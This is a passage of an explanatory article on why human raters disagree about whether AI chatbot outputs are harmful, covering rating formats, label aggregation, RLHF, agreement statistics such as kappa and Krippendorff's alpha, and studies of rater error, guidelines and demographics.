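# Disagreement among human raters about harmful AI outputs, and what it means for oversight

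## What do raters judge, and how is their agreement measured?

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people to judge whether the chatbots' outputs are toxic, biased, offensive or otherwise harmful. These people are called raters (or annotators or labellers), and each judgment they record is a label. Developers use the labels to train and test their models. Raters often label the same output differently. Sometimes one of them has misread it or clicked the wrong button, but careful raters also disagree because they hold different standards. In either case, the labels affect what the trained model produces, and many plans for supervising more capable AI systems also depend on human judgment.

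In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot for a joke about old people and computers to tell at an office party. The chatbot replies that Grandpa changed his password to "incorrect" so the error message would remind him of it. Two raters disagree about whether the reply is harmful, though neither has misunderstood anything. One marks it harmless because the joke is mild, even affectionate, and is what the user wanted. The other marks it harmful because it relies on the idea that old people can't use computers, and some colleagues at the party may be sixty and tired of hearing that.

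### What raters see and how they answer

Raters rarely see a reply on its own. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) showed raters whole conversations of up to five turns, in which a person had tried to provoke a chatbot, and asked them to judge the chatbot's last reply. In the smaller of the two collections, which has 350 conversations, each rater answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy. Raters could answer "No", "Yes" or "Unsure", and the researchers counted a rater as calling the conversation unsafe if any answer was "Yes". Two raters who call a conversation unsafe for unrelated reasons therefore count as agreeing on the overall label.

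Graded scales give raters more options than a yes-or-no question. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) uses three datasets with such scales. In one, raters answer "no", "maybe" or "yes" to whether a text is offensive. In another, they grade hate speech on three levels. In the last, they rate a text on a five-point scale from "not toxic" to "extremely toxic".

For training, raters usually make pairwise comparisons, in which they see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better or less harmful one. A statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered Jacob Zuma. The other answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added a reminder to check a recent source, and its reply won. A fact helps to settle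 that comparison but not the choice between the password joke and a joke about the office printer, yet both are recorded the same way, as one winner and one loser.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which shares the survey's title, describes two finer scales for comparing replies. A five-point scale runs from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other, with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale doesn't allow ties. But developers have commonly reduced these ratings to a winner and a loser before training on them. This discards the strength of the rater's preference, a loss that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as the weak point of pairwise comparisons generally.

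Some projects collect several kinds of judgment at once. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, about 40 contractors rated the quality of each output from 1 to 7 and answered yes/no questions about features such as violent content, harmful advice or denigrating a protected class. They then ranked all the outputs for the prompt. They were told to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same person could honestly rank the same two outputs in opposite orders.

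### Toxic, offensive, biased or unsafe

These words mean different things, and the answer for the password joke depends on which one raters are asked about. Toxicity is mostly a matter of wording. Ouyang and colleagues defined it for their raters as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable text", and the joke is none of those things. Offensiveness concerns a reader's reaction, so the answer depends on whether the rater has in mind a 25-year-old at the party or the colleague about to retire.

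Bias or stereotyping depends on what a text implies about a group, so even a polite sentence can be biased. Raters' judgments depend heavily on the exact question. Aroyo and colleagues summarise unfair bias as content that incites hatred against an individual or group. The joke doesn't fit that description, but a rater asked whether it relies on a stereotype would have to say yes. A safety violation is a breach of the developer's rules. The policy questions in DICES cover replies that promote a brand or a celebrity, which hardly anybody would call offensive.

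Asking raters one broad question about harm doesn't avoid this problem. Early in their project, Ouyang and colleagues asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because raters had to guess too much about how people would use the output. Their later toxicity scale ran from 0 to 2, and the middle value covered text that is slightly toxic or that "could be considered toxic by some people". A rater who finds a text a little rude and a rater who sees nothing wrong with it but expects others to object would both give it a 1, so anyone reading the data cannot tell which reason a rater had.

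### Combining the labels

Most annotation projects collect only three to five ratings per conversation, according to Aroyo and colleagues, and developers must then turn those ratings into data a model can train on. They usually do this by majority vote, giving each item the label that most of its raters chose and discarding the other ratings. If three of five raters call the password joke harmful, it gets the same "harmful" label as a death threat that all five call harmful.

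On graded scales, developers can average the ratings instead. This keeps more information but can hide disagreement. A mean of 2 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 4 may come from raters who all found the text moderately toxic, or from a group split evenly between "not toxic" and "extremely toxic". A soft label records the split, for instance "60% called this harmful". In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) says the choice depends on the raters' role: a majority vote is usually good enough when they are all trying to apply one standard, but a percentage is better when the developer wants to know how opinion in a community divides.

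When a panel is small, its majority label depends partly on which raters happen to be chosen. Suppose 40% of all available raters would call a reply unsafe. If panels are drawn at random, about 35% of three-person panels would have an unsafe majority, and in those cases the dataset would record the reply as unsafe. For five-person panels, the figure is still about 32%.

With a large panel, the majority label depends less on which raters happen to be chosen, but it's still unclear whose standard that label reflects. Aroyo and colleagues had 123 people each rate all 350 conversations in the smaller collection, and removed 19 of them for careless work. They also had a trust-and-safety expert label each conversation, with a pool of five experts checking the result. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. The expert called 30% of the conversations unsafe when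 the majority called them safe, and 4% safe when the majority called them unsafe.

### From labels to a trained model, and the idea of scalable oversight

The standard way to use labels to shape a model's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues did it in three steps. Contractors and researchers first assembled about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations of good answers, and OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked outputs for 33,000 prompts, four to nine outputs at a time, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number, which is higher for replies that raters would probably prefer. In the last step, the language model produced replies, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm adjusted the language model to get higher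 scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. That step used no new human labels, so raters influenced the final model only through the reward model's scores and the earlier demonstrations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that developers of production systems rarely do this in a single pass and instead keep updating the comparisons and the reward model. RLHF is now one of several stages of training, as Lambert explains, and part of the comparison data comes from AI judges, which are language models that replace human raters. The share that comes from AI judges at the leading labs is not public.

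Scalable oversight methods aim to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge well unaided, such as checking a very large program. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite two definitions of the problem. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as how to use a limited amount of human oversight effectively in training, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) as how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes it as giving accurate training feedback on tasks too complex for people to check directly. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several methods, including debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. These methods are still mostly research proposals, and Bodkin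 and colleagues report no documented case of a frontier lab using such a protocol in production. The definitions all concern tasks that are too big or too hard, but the two raters disagree even about the password joke, which anyone can read in ten seconds.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is raw agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It includes matches that happen by chance. Two people who each flag one output in ten at random, without reading anything, will agree 82% of the time, nearly always on outputs that neither flagged.

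Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 for two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the raw agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each rater kept their own overall rate of flagging but spread the flags at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

Suppose two raters see 100 outputs. Each flags 10 as harmful, and 5 of those are the same outputs. The first rater alone flags 5, the second alone flags another 5, and neither flags the remaining 85. The raters agree on 5 + 85 = 90 outputs, so raw agreement is 90%. By chance they would both flag 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of outputs and both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

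This generally happens when harms are rare. Raters pass most outputs, so chance agreement is already high, which leaves little room for them to show agreement beyond chance. The table compares this pair with two other invented pairs, who also judge 100 outputs and agree on 90.

| Case | Flags per rater | Flagged by both | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare harm, half the flags shared | 10 | 5 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
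| Common harm, most flags shared | 50 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Rare harm, no flags shared | 5 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

The last pair never agreed that an output was harmful, yet their raw agreement is as high as any other pair's. Statisticians call the combination of high raw agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox, and *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* works through similar cases, including one where kappa is negative. Harm need not be rare for the paradox to occur. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that it is enough for one rater to strongly favour one answer.

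Researchers differ on whether kappa or raw agreement is the misleading number. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa because lopsided labels, which are common in safety evaluation, can lower kappa even when judges mostly agree. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) warns that raw agreement can rise even when raters seldom agree on the rare positives, since every shared "no" counts as a match. It judges whether raw agreement is suitable by asking if confirming that a harm is absent is worth as much as confirming that it is present. For harm screening, the problem with raw agreement seems more serious, because the goal is usually to find the few bad outputs. Calculating agreement separately for each answer helps. In the first row of the table, the two raters raised 20 flags between them and 10 of those match, so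 agreement is 50% on "harmful" and 94% on "harmless".

*Measuring agreement among several raters* relays an objection to the chance correction from the statistician Kilem Gwet, that the overall frequencies of the labels are a poor guide to how often raters agree by chance. An alternative score, AC1, uses a different baseline and gives the first pair in the table 0.88 instead of 0.44. But *Multi-Label Agreement* notes that AC1 can be positive even for raters who label independently of each other. For example, the two people flagging one output in ten at random would score 0.78.

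Kappa handles two raters who label every item. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, copes with missing labels, and has become a standard choice for rater pools. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. As with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On a graded scale, alpha can give large gaps more weight than small ones. Its interval version squares the distances, so a 0 against a 4 counts sixteen times as much as a 0 against a 1. For the first pair in the table, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. The two scores differ more when one rater is stricter than the other. If one rater flags 40 outputs and the other flags 10 of the same 40, kappa is 0.29 and alpha is 0.20, because alpha's chance level comes from the pooled labels and doesn't account for how strict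 each rater is.

Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8, and discard data below that. On Landis and Koch's well-known scale, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", but they based the bands on personal opinion. Coyne argues that an agreement score is a sensible quality check when raters are supposed to converge on some standard, but inappropriate when they are there to represent a divided population.

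Kappa scores from different datasets also can't be ranked directly. At the same raw agreement, changing only the share of harmful items can move kappa from 0.80 to 0.44, and researchers often choose that share. For example, Aroyo and colleagues selected their 350 conversations so that about half already had an "unsafe" label, far more than ordinary chatbot traffic would contain. Kappa also depends on the number of possible answers. If two raters each pick the right category 85% of the time and otherwise pick a wrong one at random, their kappa is 0.49 with two equally common categories and 0.66 with five.

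The rating format also affects how much agreement to expect by chance. When raters choose between two replies, chance agreement is about one half, leaving ties aside. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which then corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. The pair in the worked example had almost exactly the same kappa, although they agreed on 90 outputs out of 100.

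## How much do raters disagree, and how much of it is error?

Agreement scores for judgments of hate speech, toxicity and offensiveness mostly fall between about 0.2 and 0.5, far below the 0.8 that social scientists usually want. Careless mistakes explain part of the disagreement, probably less than half in the two datasets that allow a rough estimate.

### The size of the disagreement

Researchers first measured rater disagreement on social media posts. For *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) collected 541 German tweets about the refugee crisis, and two of the six researchers labelled each tweet for hate speech. They then showed 20 tweets to 56 internet users, who said whether each was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it and how offensive it was. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had at least ten crowdworkers check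 each of 115,737 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages for personal attacks.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets of ratings for pairs of chatbot replies. In MultiPref, four raters said which reply in each pair they preferred and how strongly. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each reply from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the researchers took the difference between a rater's two scores as that rater's preference.

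The table gives the agreement scores. Weighted kappa penalises a large gap between two ratings more than a small one.

| Study | What raters judged | Raters per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, researchers | Hate speech in 541 tweets | 2 | alpha 0.38 |
| Ross and colleagues, survey | Three questions about 20 tweets | 25 or 31 | alpha 0.18 to 0.29 |
| Wulczyn and colleagues | Personal attacks in 115,737 comments | 10 or more | alpha 0.45 |
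| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Better of two replies, 10,000 pairs | 4 | weighted kappa 0.27 |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Better of two replies, 12,000 pairs | 3 to 5 | weighted kappa 0.39 |

The Wikipedia score is the highest, perhaps partly because Wulczyn and colleagues tried several wordings of their question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement.

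Experience with the subject doesn't reliably make raters agree. The six researchers in the first row knew the published definitions of hate speech but still disagreed. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites a kappa of 0.25 among people who had experienced online harassment, rating tweets on a four-point toxicity scale. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a kappa of 0.46 between expert moderators of a popular Reddit forum.

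Raters disagree most about items that at least some of them find harmful. Gordon and colleagues describe a set of about 24,000 tweets with 92% agreement overall. A majority of coders called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but all the coders did so for only 1.3%. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), the average disagreement score was 0.50 for posts that the majority called hateful and 0.13 for the rest. Some of that difference is arithmetic, because if three raters each flagged a few posts at random, nearly every post with a "hateful" majority would have a two-to-one split, and nearly every other post would have three matching labels.

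People also disagree with automatic classifiers about comments the classifiers score as clearly toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* compared people's ratings with those of Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. When Perspective gave a comment a 90% chance of being toxic, only half of the participants agreed that it was toxic.

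The largest collection on chatbot safety is DICES, whose two parts together hold 1,340 conversations and over 2.5 million ratings. For the larger part, Aroyo and colleagues recruited 173 raters in India and the United States, and 60 to 70 of them answered 24 questions about each of the 990 conversations. In the smaller part, after the researchers had removed careless raters, just over 60% of the overall ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Aroyo and colleagues report many disagreements within conversations, which these percentages alone can't show, since they would be the same if all the raters had called the same third of the conversations unsafe. They also say that a diverse rater pool disagrees much more.

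The evidence on bias is thinner and partly points the other way. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, analysed only the DICES answers about bias and found that raters did not divide into opposing camps on most conversations. They suggest that the chatbot's earlier safety training made the remaining bad replies easier to recognise than hateful comments by people. Researchers also measure bias in ways that can conflict. Islam (2026), in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, rewrote climate messages aimed at different audiences, such as men and women, to make them more alike on an index of persuasive wording. Two families of AI judges then rated the messages as less alike in tone. A rater could therefore defend labelling the rewritten messages as either more or less biased.

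Zhang and colleagues found that raters preferred opposite replies in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so anyone who downloaded it saw more consensus than there was.

Neither dataset is limited to harm, and most of the disputes were about something else. The researchers read samples of disputed pairs and recorded every likely cause. Length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref disputes and 44% of the HelpSteer2 disputes. Mistakes in a reply, which one rater may have missed or taken less seriously, contributed to 14% and 24%. Refusals on safety grounds came up in 16% of the MultiPref disputes and none of the HelpSteer2 disputes. In a fifth of the MultiPref disputes, both replies were refusals and the raters disagreed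 about which was better. The researchers agreed only moderately with each other about the causes, with a kappa just under 0.6.

### Careless raters

In the password-joke example, the two raters hold different values, but the same two labels could have had other causes. One rater might have clicked without reading, or overlooked that the joke was for an office party. One might have thought the question was about insults and the other that it was about stereotypes. Or both might see the same mild stereotype and differ only in how bad a reply has to be before they call it harmful. Researchers need more than the labels to tell these causes apart.

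The simplest way to detect inattentive raters is to check how long they took. Aroyo and colleagues counted how often each rater took less than a half, a third or a quarter of the median time, and looked for raters who gave every conversation the same label. Wulczyn and colleagues used test questions with known answers. Crowdworkers had to get at least 70% right, first on a ten-question test and then on further test questions hidden among the real ones. This excluded roughly the worst 2% of workers. The researchers also dropped labels where the same worker had marked one comment as both an attack and not an attack.

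Test questions are a good way to screen out careless raters only if the answers are beyond dispute. Otherwise they also exclude attentive raters with unusual views. Scores based on agreement with other raters have the same problem. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) applied one such score, from the CrowdTruth framework, to a set of toxicity ratings and removed the lowest-scoring raters: 12 Republicans, 3 Democrats and 2 Independents. The counts can't show whether the Republicans had been careless or had honestly disagreed with the other raters.

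*NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical model that tries to avoid this mistake by jointly estimating each rater's competence and the items on which groups consistently give different labels. People who share a minority view tend to disagree with the majority on the same items and in the same direction, whereas a spammer's labels match nobody's, so the model can discount the spammer and keep the minority's label. The model requires each rater's group as an input, so it can't identify a sincere view held by only one person.

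### Asking the same person twice

A more direct way to find slips is to give raters the same item again. Gordon and colleagues did this with a Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million online comments, each rated by four to ten people. Of the ratings, 100,696 were repeats. They define a rater's primary label as the answer that person would give most often if they rated the item many times, attentively and without remembering earlier answers. The flip rate, f, is the chance that a rating differs from the rater's primary label.

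Nobody can observe a primary label directly, but the flip rate follows from how often people contradict themselves. On a yes-or-no question, two answers from one person match if both are primary or both are flips. The chance that they differ, r, is therefore

r = 2f(1 − f), which gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Few comments had enough repeat ratings for a separate estimate, so Gordon and colleagues grouped comments by how evenly the raters had split. Where 55% to 60% of raters had given the same label, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a flip rate of 17.6%. The average flip rate across the dataset was 12.2%, which means that a person who rates a comment twice will give different answers about one time in five.

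The next step, which gives the method the name "disagreement deconvolution", removes the estimated flips from each comment's labels. If s is the share of raters who chose a label, the estimated share who hold it as their primary label is

(s − f) / (1 − 2f)

If six of ten raters call a comment toxic and the flip rate is 17.6%, the formula adjusts the 60% to about 65%. About a third of the raters still have a stable opinion that the comment isn't toxic.

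Researchers usually test a toxicity classifier against majority labels, but Gordon and colleagues tested it against these estimated individual opinions. Their main measure was ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority label would score 1 on the usual test, but it scored only 0.73 against individual opinions. A real classifier's score fell from 0.97 to 0.73. Both scored lower on the new test because a single answer can't match everyone's opinion when people disagree.

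The same figures give a rough idea of how much of the disagreement is inconsistency. The imaginary classifier scored 0.70 before the correction for flips and 0.73 after it, so by this measure flips account for about 12% of its shortfall from a perfect score. That is probably too low. Gordon and colleagues checked the method on 2,662 cases in which someone had rated a comment at least three times, which showed that person's usual answer. The method closed only 35.5% of the gap in ROC AUC between single ratings and usual answers. If that held for the whole dataset, flips would account for about a third of the shortfall.

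They had a second way to estimate the flip rate, for datasets without repeat ratings. It predicts each person's label from the labels of people who tend to rate as they do, much as a film recommender does, and counts failed predictions as flips. It gave the imaginary classifier a score of 0.81, which puts the share at about 36%. This method probably overstates flips, because it also counts sincere opinions that no similar rater shares.

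How much of the disagreement comes from inconsistency depends on the task. When raters sorted web pages by how adult their content was, the correction raised accuracy only from 79.1% to 79.5%, so nearly all of the disagreement was stable. When raters chose which meaning a word had in a sentence, the correction raised accuracy from 98.7% to 99.7%, so slips caused most of what little disagreement there was.

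Raters can change their answer without making a mistake. Gordon and colleagues give the example of a fact-checker who is torn about an article and answers differently depending on which part they have in mind. A rater can also give the same answer each time because they have misunderstood the instructions, so a stable answer doesn't necessarily reflect their values.

### Giving one's own view or applying a rule

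Researchers can test whether unclear instructions cause disagreement by changing the instructions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of labelling a developer may want in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own views, as they would in a survey, while in prescriptive labelling they apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it. For the password joke, a descriptive question would be "Do you find this reply harmful?" and a prescriptive one might be "Does this reply attribute a weakness to people because of their age?" The two raters could both answer yes to the second question and still disagree about the first.

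Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. They asked one group for their personal feelings. They asked the other two whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech, giving one group detailed guidelines and the other only a short definition.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
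| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

People given the short definition also disagreed about much the same tweets as people who gave their own views, which suggests that they fell back on their own views.

Because raters were assigned to the groups at random, careless raters should have been about equally common in each. Pairs of raters disagreed on 6.3% of tweets when they followed the detailed guidelines, compared with 26.1% when they gave their own views. Even if all the disagreement under the guidelines came from mistakes, the same rate of mistakes would explain only about a quarter of the disagreement in the own-view group. The true share could be somewhat higher, because raters are more likely to answer inconsistently on a borderline tweet when they have no rule to check it against.

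The high agreement under detailed guidelines shows that the raters could apply someone else's view of hate speech, not that they came to share a view of their own. This may be enough for a company that wants to enforce its content policy, and a disagreement then means that either a rater has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need rewriting. In descriptive labelling, however, a low agreement score is not a sign of bad data.

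Both approaches take a lot of work. Röttger and colleagues say that getting a representative picture of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item. Prescriptive labelling needs guidelines that cover nearly every case (Facebook's, which leaked in 2021, ran to 300 pages), and somebody has to decide which view the guidelines will contain. They argue that most datasets follow neither approach properly, so their labels mix personal opinion with incomplete rules. The InstructGPT toxicity scale, with its ambiguous middle value, is an example.

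Other studies also found that a definition alone does little to make raters agree. Ross and colleagues showed 25 of their survey participants Twitter's rule against hateful conduct above every tweet, and showed the other 31 no definition. Reliability was not consistently higher with the rule. The rule did change people's answers, though. Participants who saw it wanted to ban 33% of the tweets on average, compared with 18% in the other group. They also gave the same answer to "Is this hate speech?" and "Should Twitter ban it?" in all but 18 of 500 cases, so they had accepted that hate speech should be banned but still disagreed about which tweets were hate speech.

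In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate the offensiveness of 40 social media comments each. Ratings differed significantly between regions, even after controlling for gender, age and socio-economic status. The differences remained whether or not participants had received a definition of offensiveness. Language might explain some of them, since all the comments were in English and participants reported their own fluency. The researchers also chose half of the comments because earlier raters were likely to disagree on them, so the study doesn't show how much regions differ on ordinary comments.

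Discussion between raters seems to raise agreement more than a definition does. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), annotators who knew Myanmar's politics labelled the same posts in pairs and then gave each other feedback. Their raw agreement rose from 69% to 93% over four rounds. The increase is hard to interpret because discussion can clear up a misunderstood instruction, but it can also teach a rater what their partner will say. Hate speech was also rare in the posts, so part of the 93% is agreement about harmless posts.

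### Missing context and faulty items

Raters sometimes disagree because the item is unclear. A rater who doesn't know what a reply was responding to has to guess, and two raters may guess differently. Ross and colleagues removed replies and retweets from their collection for this reason. Aroyo and colleagues began their questionnaire by asking whether the conversation was understandable and on a topic the rater knew. A developer can use these answers to check whether disagreement is concentrated among raters who were unsure what they were reading.

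Knowledge of context can also differ between groups. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos point out that most raters may miss coded language that members of the targeted minority recognise at once. A lone dissenter could then be the only rater who understood the comment, and a majority vote would discard that rater's label.

In Zhang and colleagues' chatbot comparisons, about a fifth of the disagreements in each dataset involved a request that could reasonably be read in more than one way. For example, one user told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One reply described what such a server does, and the other responded as if it were one. Raters who preferred different replies may have understood the request differently, and a clearer request might have resolved their disagreement.

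Researchers can also ask raters to explain their labels. For *Hatemoji* (2021), a test of how well classifiers detect hateful uses of emoji, three experienced annotators labelled 3,930 short test cases under detailed guidelines. They disagreed about 289 cases or flagged them as unrealistic. The researchers then interviewed each annotator to separate annotators' mistakes from problems with the cases, and found that 119 of the 289 (about 40%) were ambiguous or unrealistic. Such interviews are practical for a few hundred items but not for 100,000.

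### Different thresholds

Two people can agree about which comments are worse and still label many of them differently, because one has a higher threshold for calling a comment hateful. To detect this, a researcher has to compare each rater's labels across many items. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses Rasch measurement, a method from educational testing that gives each rater a separate number for their threshold. The paper applies it to 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people rated on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide.

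The model predicts how likely a rater is to choose one answer, such as "strongly agree", over the next milder one, "agree":

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability of the more hateful answer, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the milder one. θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard it is to get a yes to that question, α is the rater's threshold, and τₖ is the size of the step between the two answers. If one rater is equally likely to choose either answer for a comment, another rater whose threshold is one unit higher would choose the more hateful answer about 27% of the time.

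To compare raters who mostly read different comments, the model needs some overlap between them. The researchers who built the corpus collected more than 200 ratings for each of 70 reference comments and used these to build the scale. Some raters' labels may still not fit after the model has allowed for how strict or lenient each rater is. These raters rank the comments differently from the others, which might mean different values, a misunderstanding or careless work.

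### Asking raters what others would say

Another method, called vicarious annotation, asks raters to predict other people's answers as well as give their own. Pandita and colleagues analysed 2,338 comments on YouTube videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Raters said whether they found each comment offensive and whether they thought people with other political leanings would.

The predictions help separate differences in values from misreadings. If a Democrat finds a comment inoffensive but correctly predicts that Republicans will be offended, the Democrat has understood the comment and knows that the other group applies a different standard. If the prediction is wrong, the Democrat may have missed something in the comment or misjudged Republicans.

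Raters in this dataset often disagreed with others of the same political affiliation. Alpha was 0.18 among Democrats, 0.14 among Republicans and 0.21 among Independents. Comments attacking one party also did not always offend that party's members more. For example, one comment directed mild swearing at Democrats over the counting of Covid deaths, and 66% of Democratic raters found it offensive, compared with 78% of Republican raters.

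Pandita and colleagues then compared each group's predictions with the other group's own answers, using a version of alpha designed to compare two groups. Democrats predicting for Republicans scored 0.13, and Republicans predicting for Democrats scored 0.14. Independents scored 0.18 predicting for Democrats and 0.16 for Republicans, about the same as the agreement within each party. In principle, a developer could recruit fewer people from a group whose answers others can predict, but matching the agreement within a party isn't much of an achievement when its members agree so little.

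### Why three raters are too few

Suppose three people rate a reply, and two call it safe and one unsafe. All three may really consider it safe, and one of them slipped. If each person slips 12.2% of the time, the average flip rate in the Jigsaw data, a panel like this will split about 32% of the time. But panels of three will split just as often if nobody slips and 12.2% of the rater pool sincerely considers the reply unsafe, so we can't tell from the split which explanation is right.

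Adding more raters doesn't solve this on its own, because about 12 out of 100 would call the reply unsafe in either case. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher needs to ask the same people again or know something else about the dissenters, such as whether they also dissent together on other items or belong to the same group.

Small panels also make it hard to study how groups of raters differ. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos use a polarisation score that is near 0 when ratings cluster around one value and near 1 when they form separate peaks. In a simulated example, the ratings of a misogynistic comment score 0.62 overall, but only 0.10 among women and 0.37 among men, so much of the disagreement is between women and men. The score needs at least three ratings from each group, so five raters are too few to compare two groups. If five people rate a comment 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, no three of them agree,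 so no way of grouping them can explain the split. The researchers found many such comments in two datasets with five or six raters per comment.

Pooling ratings across many comments doesn't solve the problem, because the differences can cancel out. If women find one comment toxic and men find another toxic, each group looks internally divided once the ratings are combined. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that researchers typically need no more than 20 raters per comment to attribute a split to groups reliably, though 20 is still at least four times the usual number. A developer doesn't have to pay for that many on every item. Gordon and colleagues suggest measuring disagreement in a small pilot first. They say 1,000 examples can be enough to estimate the best any classifier could do, even though that is far too few to train a good one.

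## Do demographics, culture or attitudes explain the disagreement?

Groups of raters differ in how they judge harm, but a rater's group is a poor guide to how that person will answer. In eight safety datasets, age, gender and ethnicity together accounted for only about 5% of the differences in strictness between raters, and the part of the world they came from also accounted for about 5%. So if the rater who objects to the password joke is 61 and the rater who passes it is 25, age may not be the reason they disagree. Attitudes can account for more, at least when the content bears directly on them.

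### Who flags more comments

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports ratings from 17,280 people in the United States, who each rated 20 comments from a collection of 107,620 Twitter, Reddit and 4chan posts. The researchers estimated how each trait or experience changed the odds that someone would call a random comment at least "moderately toxic", with the others held constant. Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, and an odds ratio of 1 means that the trait or experience made no difference to the odds.

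| Rater | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.24 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Non-minority | 1.13 |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (not significant) |
| Woman | Man | 0.95 (not significant) |
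| Has seen others targeted | Has not | 0.78 |

If a person who doesn't consider religion important flags 20% of comments, an otherwise similar person who considers it very important would flag about 32%. Having been a target of harassment made more difference than belonging to an ethnic minority. But participants answered the questions about harassment after rating the comments, so the comments may have influenced their answers.

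The ratios describe how many comments people flag, not which ones. Very religious raters and LGBTQ+ raters both flag more than average, but they may be flagging different comments.

### Beliefs about race and speech

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, measured raters' beliefs as well as their identities. In the larger of their two studies, 641 Americans rated how offensive and how racist 15 hand-picked posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people and five contained swearwords. The other five had neither but were in African American English, a group of dialects that both people and classifiers often mistake for toxic language. Participants then answered questions about seven attitudes, including racist beliefs (such as denying that racial inequality exists), empathy, traditional values and support for unrestricted speech.

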